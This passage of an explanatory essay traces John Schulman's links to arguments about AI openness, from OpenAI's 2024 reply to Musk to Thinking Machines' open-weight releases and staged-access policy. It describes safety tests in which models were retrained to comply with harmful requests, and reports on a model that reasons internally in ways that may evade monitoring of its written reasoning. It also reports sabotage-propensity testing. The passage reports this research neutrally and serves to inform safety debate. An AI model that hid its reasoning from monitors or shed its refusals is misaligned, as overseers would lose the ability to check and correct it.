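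They wrote that Musk had understood that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016 as proof. They defined the mission as building safe and beneficial AGI and helping to create widely distributed benefits. As evidence of progress, they pointed mainly to people using OpenAI's products, including a free version with hundreds of millions of users, and mentioned open-source contributions only briefly. They also said they had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

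The email does support their claim about Musk, who had agreed in writing that OpenAI need not share the science. But in the body of the post they ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, which left a tidier impression of why OpenAI had been open in the first place. The omission kept nothing secret, because Willison (2024) quoted the complete sentence on his blog the following day. The post could also have cited Sutskever's Reddit answer, which gave the same definition of "Open".

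Schulman publicly endorsed this account of the mission in 2024 by putting his name to the post, but that doesn't show whether he already held this view in January 2016 or came to it later as costs rose. The post was also a company's defence against a lawsuit. It had five individual authors, and nobody has identified which parts were his.

### Thinking Machines and open weights

After OpenAI, Schulman joined Anthropic, which does not release the weights, or parameters, of its Claude models, so his career hasn't moved steadily towards openness. But Thinking Machines, where he is now chief scientist, has made openness a large part of its case for itself. In an early description of its purpose, the company complained that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train advanced systems, which limited both public debate and people's ability to use AI well.

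Thinking Machines gave the fullest account of its reasoning in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published on 10 July 2026. It argued that much useful knowledge is local and constantly changing, like a chef's sense of how to develop a recipe, and that no central model can collect it all. It concluded that people should be able to adapt AI to their own work, including by training its weights. On values, the company argued similarly that if a handful of laboratories decide how every AI behaves, whoever captures them gains enormous power. It would prefer many AIs with different owners that disagree and compete. It also promised to publish research, saying that people need to know how AI is made in order to shape it.

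Some of this closely resembles what OpenAI's founders said in 2015. Musk had told Levy that he wanted many AIs rather than a few, preferably tied to "an extension of individual human will". Thinking Machines describes its mission as building AI that extends human will and judgment. But Altman mainly wanted many AIs so that they could stop a dangerous one, whereas Thinking Machines mainly wants them because people know and value different things. The company accepted that people who can shape a model deeply can also misuse it.

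The company has a commercial interest in this position. It sells Tinker, a service for customising models, and has acknowledged that it benefits when customers make use of what sets them apart. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described the strategy as a bet that businesses care more about having a model they can customise than about having the smartest general one. OpenAI also had a practical reason for openness in 2016, but Sutskever gave it only in private.

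Thinking Machines has acted on its argument by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The first, with 975 billion parameters, came out on 15 July. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced that the full weights were available "so that people can make it their own". *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reported that the second model, released on 30 July, performed comparably with 276 billion parameters.

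A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company took this into account. It ran its own tests and had four outside organisations look for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It also retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The retrained versions offered no more help than existing open models, so the company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

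This test is far more concrete than anything Brockman or Sutskever offered on Reddit, but it is relative. If every developer compares its model with those already available, the overall danger can gradually rise without any release failing the test. The comparison also gives no guidance to a laboratory whose model is the most capable yet. Thinking Machines recognised that its approach would have to change as its models neared the frontier, and it had not yet decided what evidence should allow or stop a wider release.

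For stronger models it proposed widening access in stages. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported. A developer might first let a limited group use the model on the developer's own computers, then let the public use it under monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence justified it. Customers can retrain a model through Tinker while the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who abuses it.

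Brockman would probably have recognised this as a tactic serving a larger goal. But Sutskever expected openness to shrink as AI became more powerful, while Thinking Machines hopes that better defences will let it open models it once had to hold back. As the company said, this depends on defences improving as fast as the models do.

The company soon used the stages for a stronger model, which it made available through Tinker on 5 November with closed weights. In Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it said it intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. It released a smaller model with open weights on 20 November.

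The smaller model passes each token through its middle layers three times, so it can reason more without writing it down. This could make it harder to monitor, because people often check on a model by reading its reasoning. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reported tests on a research version with an adjustable number of passes. With three passes instead of one, the length of task it could manage without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds to 37. Its written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and the extra passes did not make it more prone to sabotage. The company also released the research version, so outsiders can check these findings, much as Schulman had wanted Gym's users to check one another's.

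When Patel introduced Schulman and two other guests in September 2026, he said they could speak on the record because they worked at "somewhat open-ish" companies. Schulman is a senior figure at a company that argues for open weights, but its credo and release policy are company statements, and no view in either is attributed to him.
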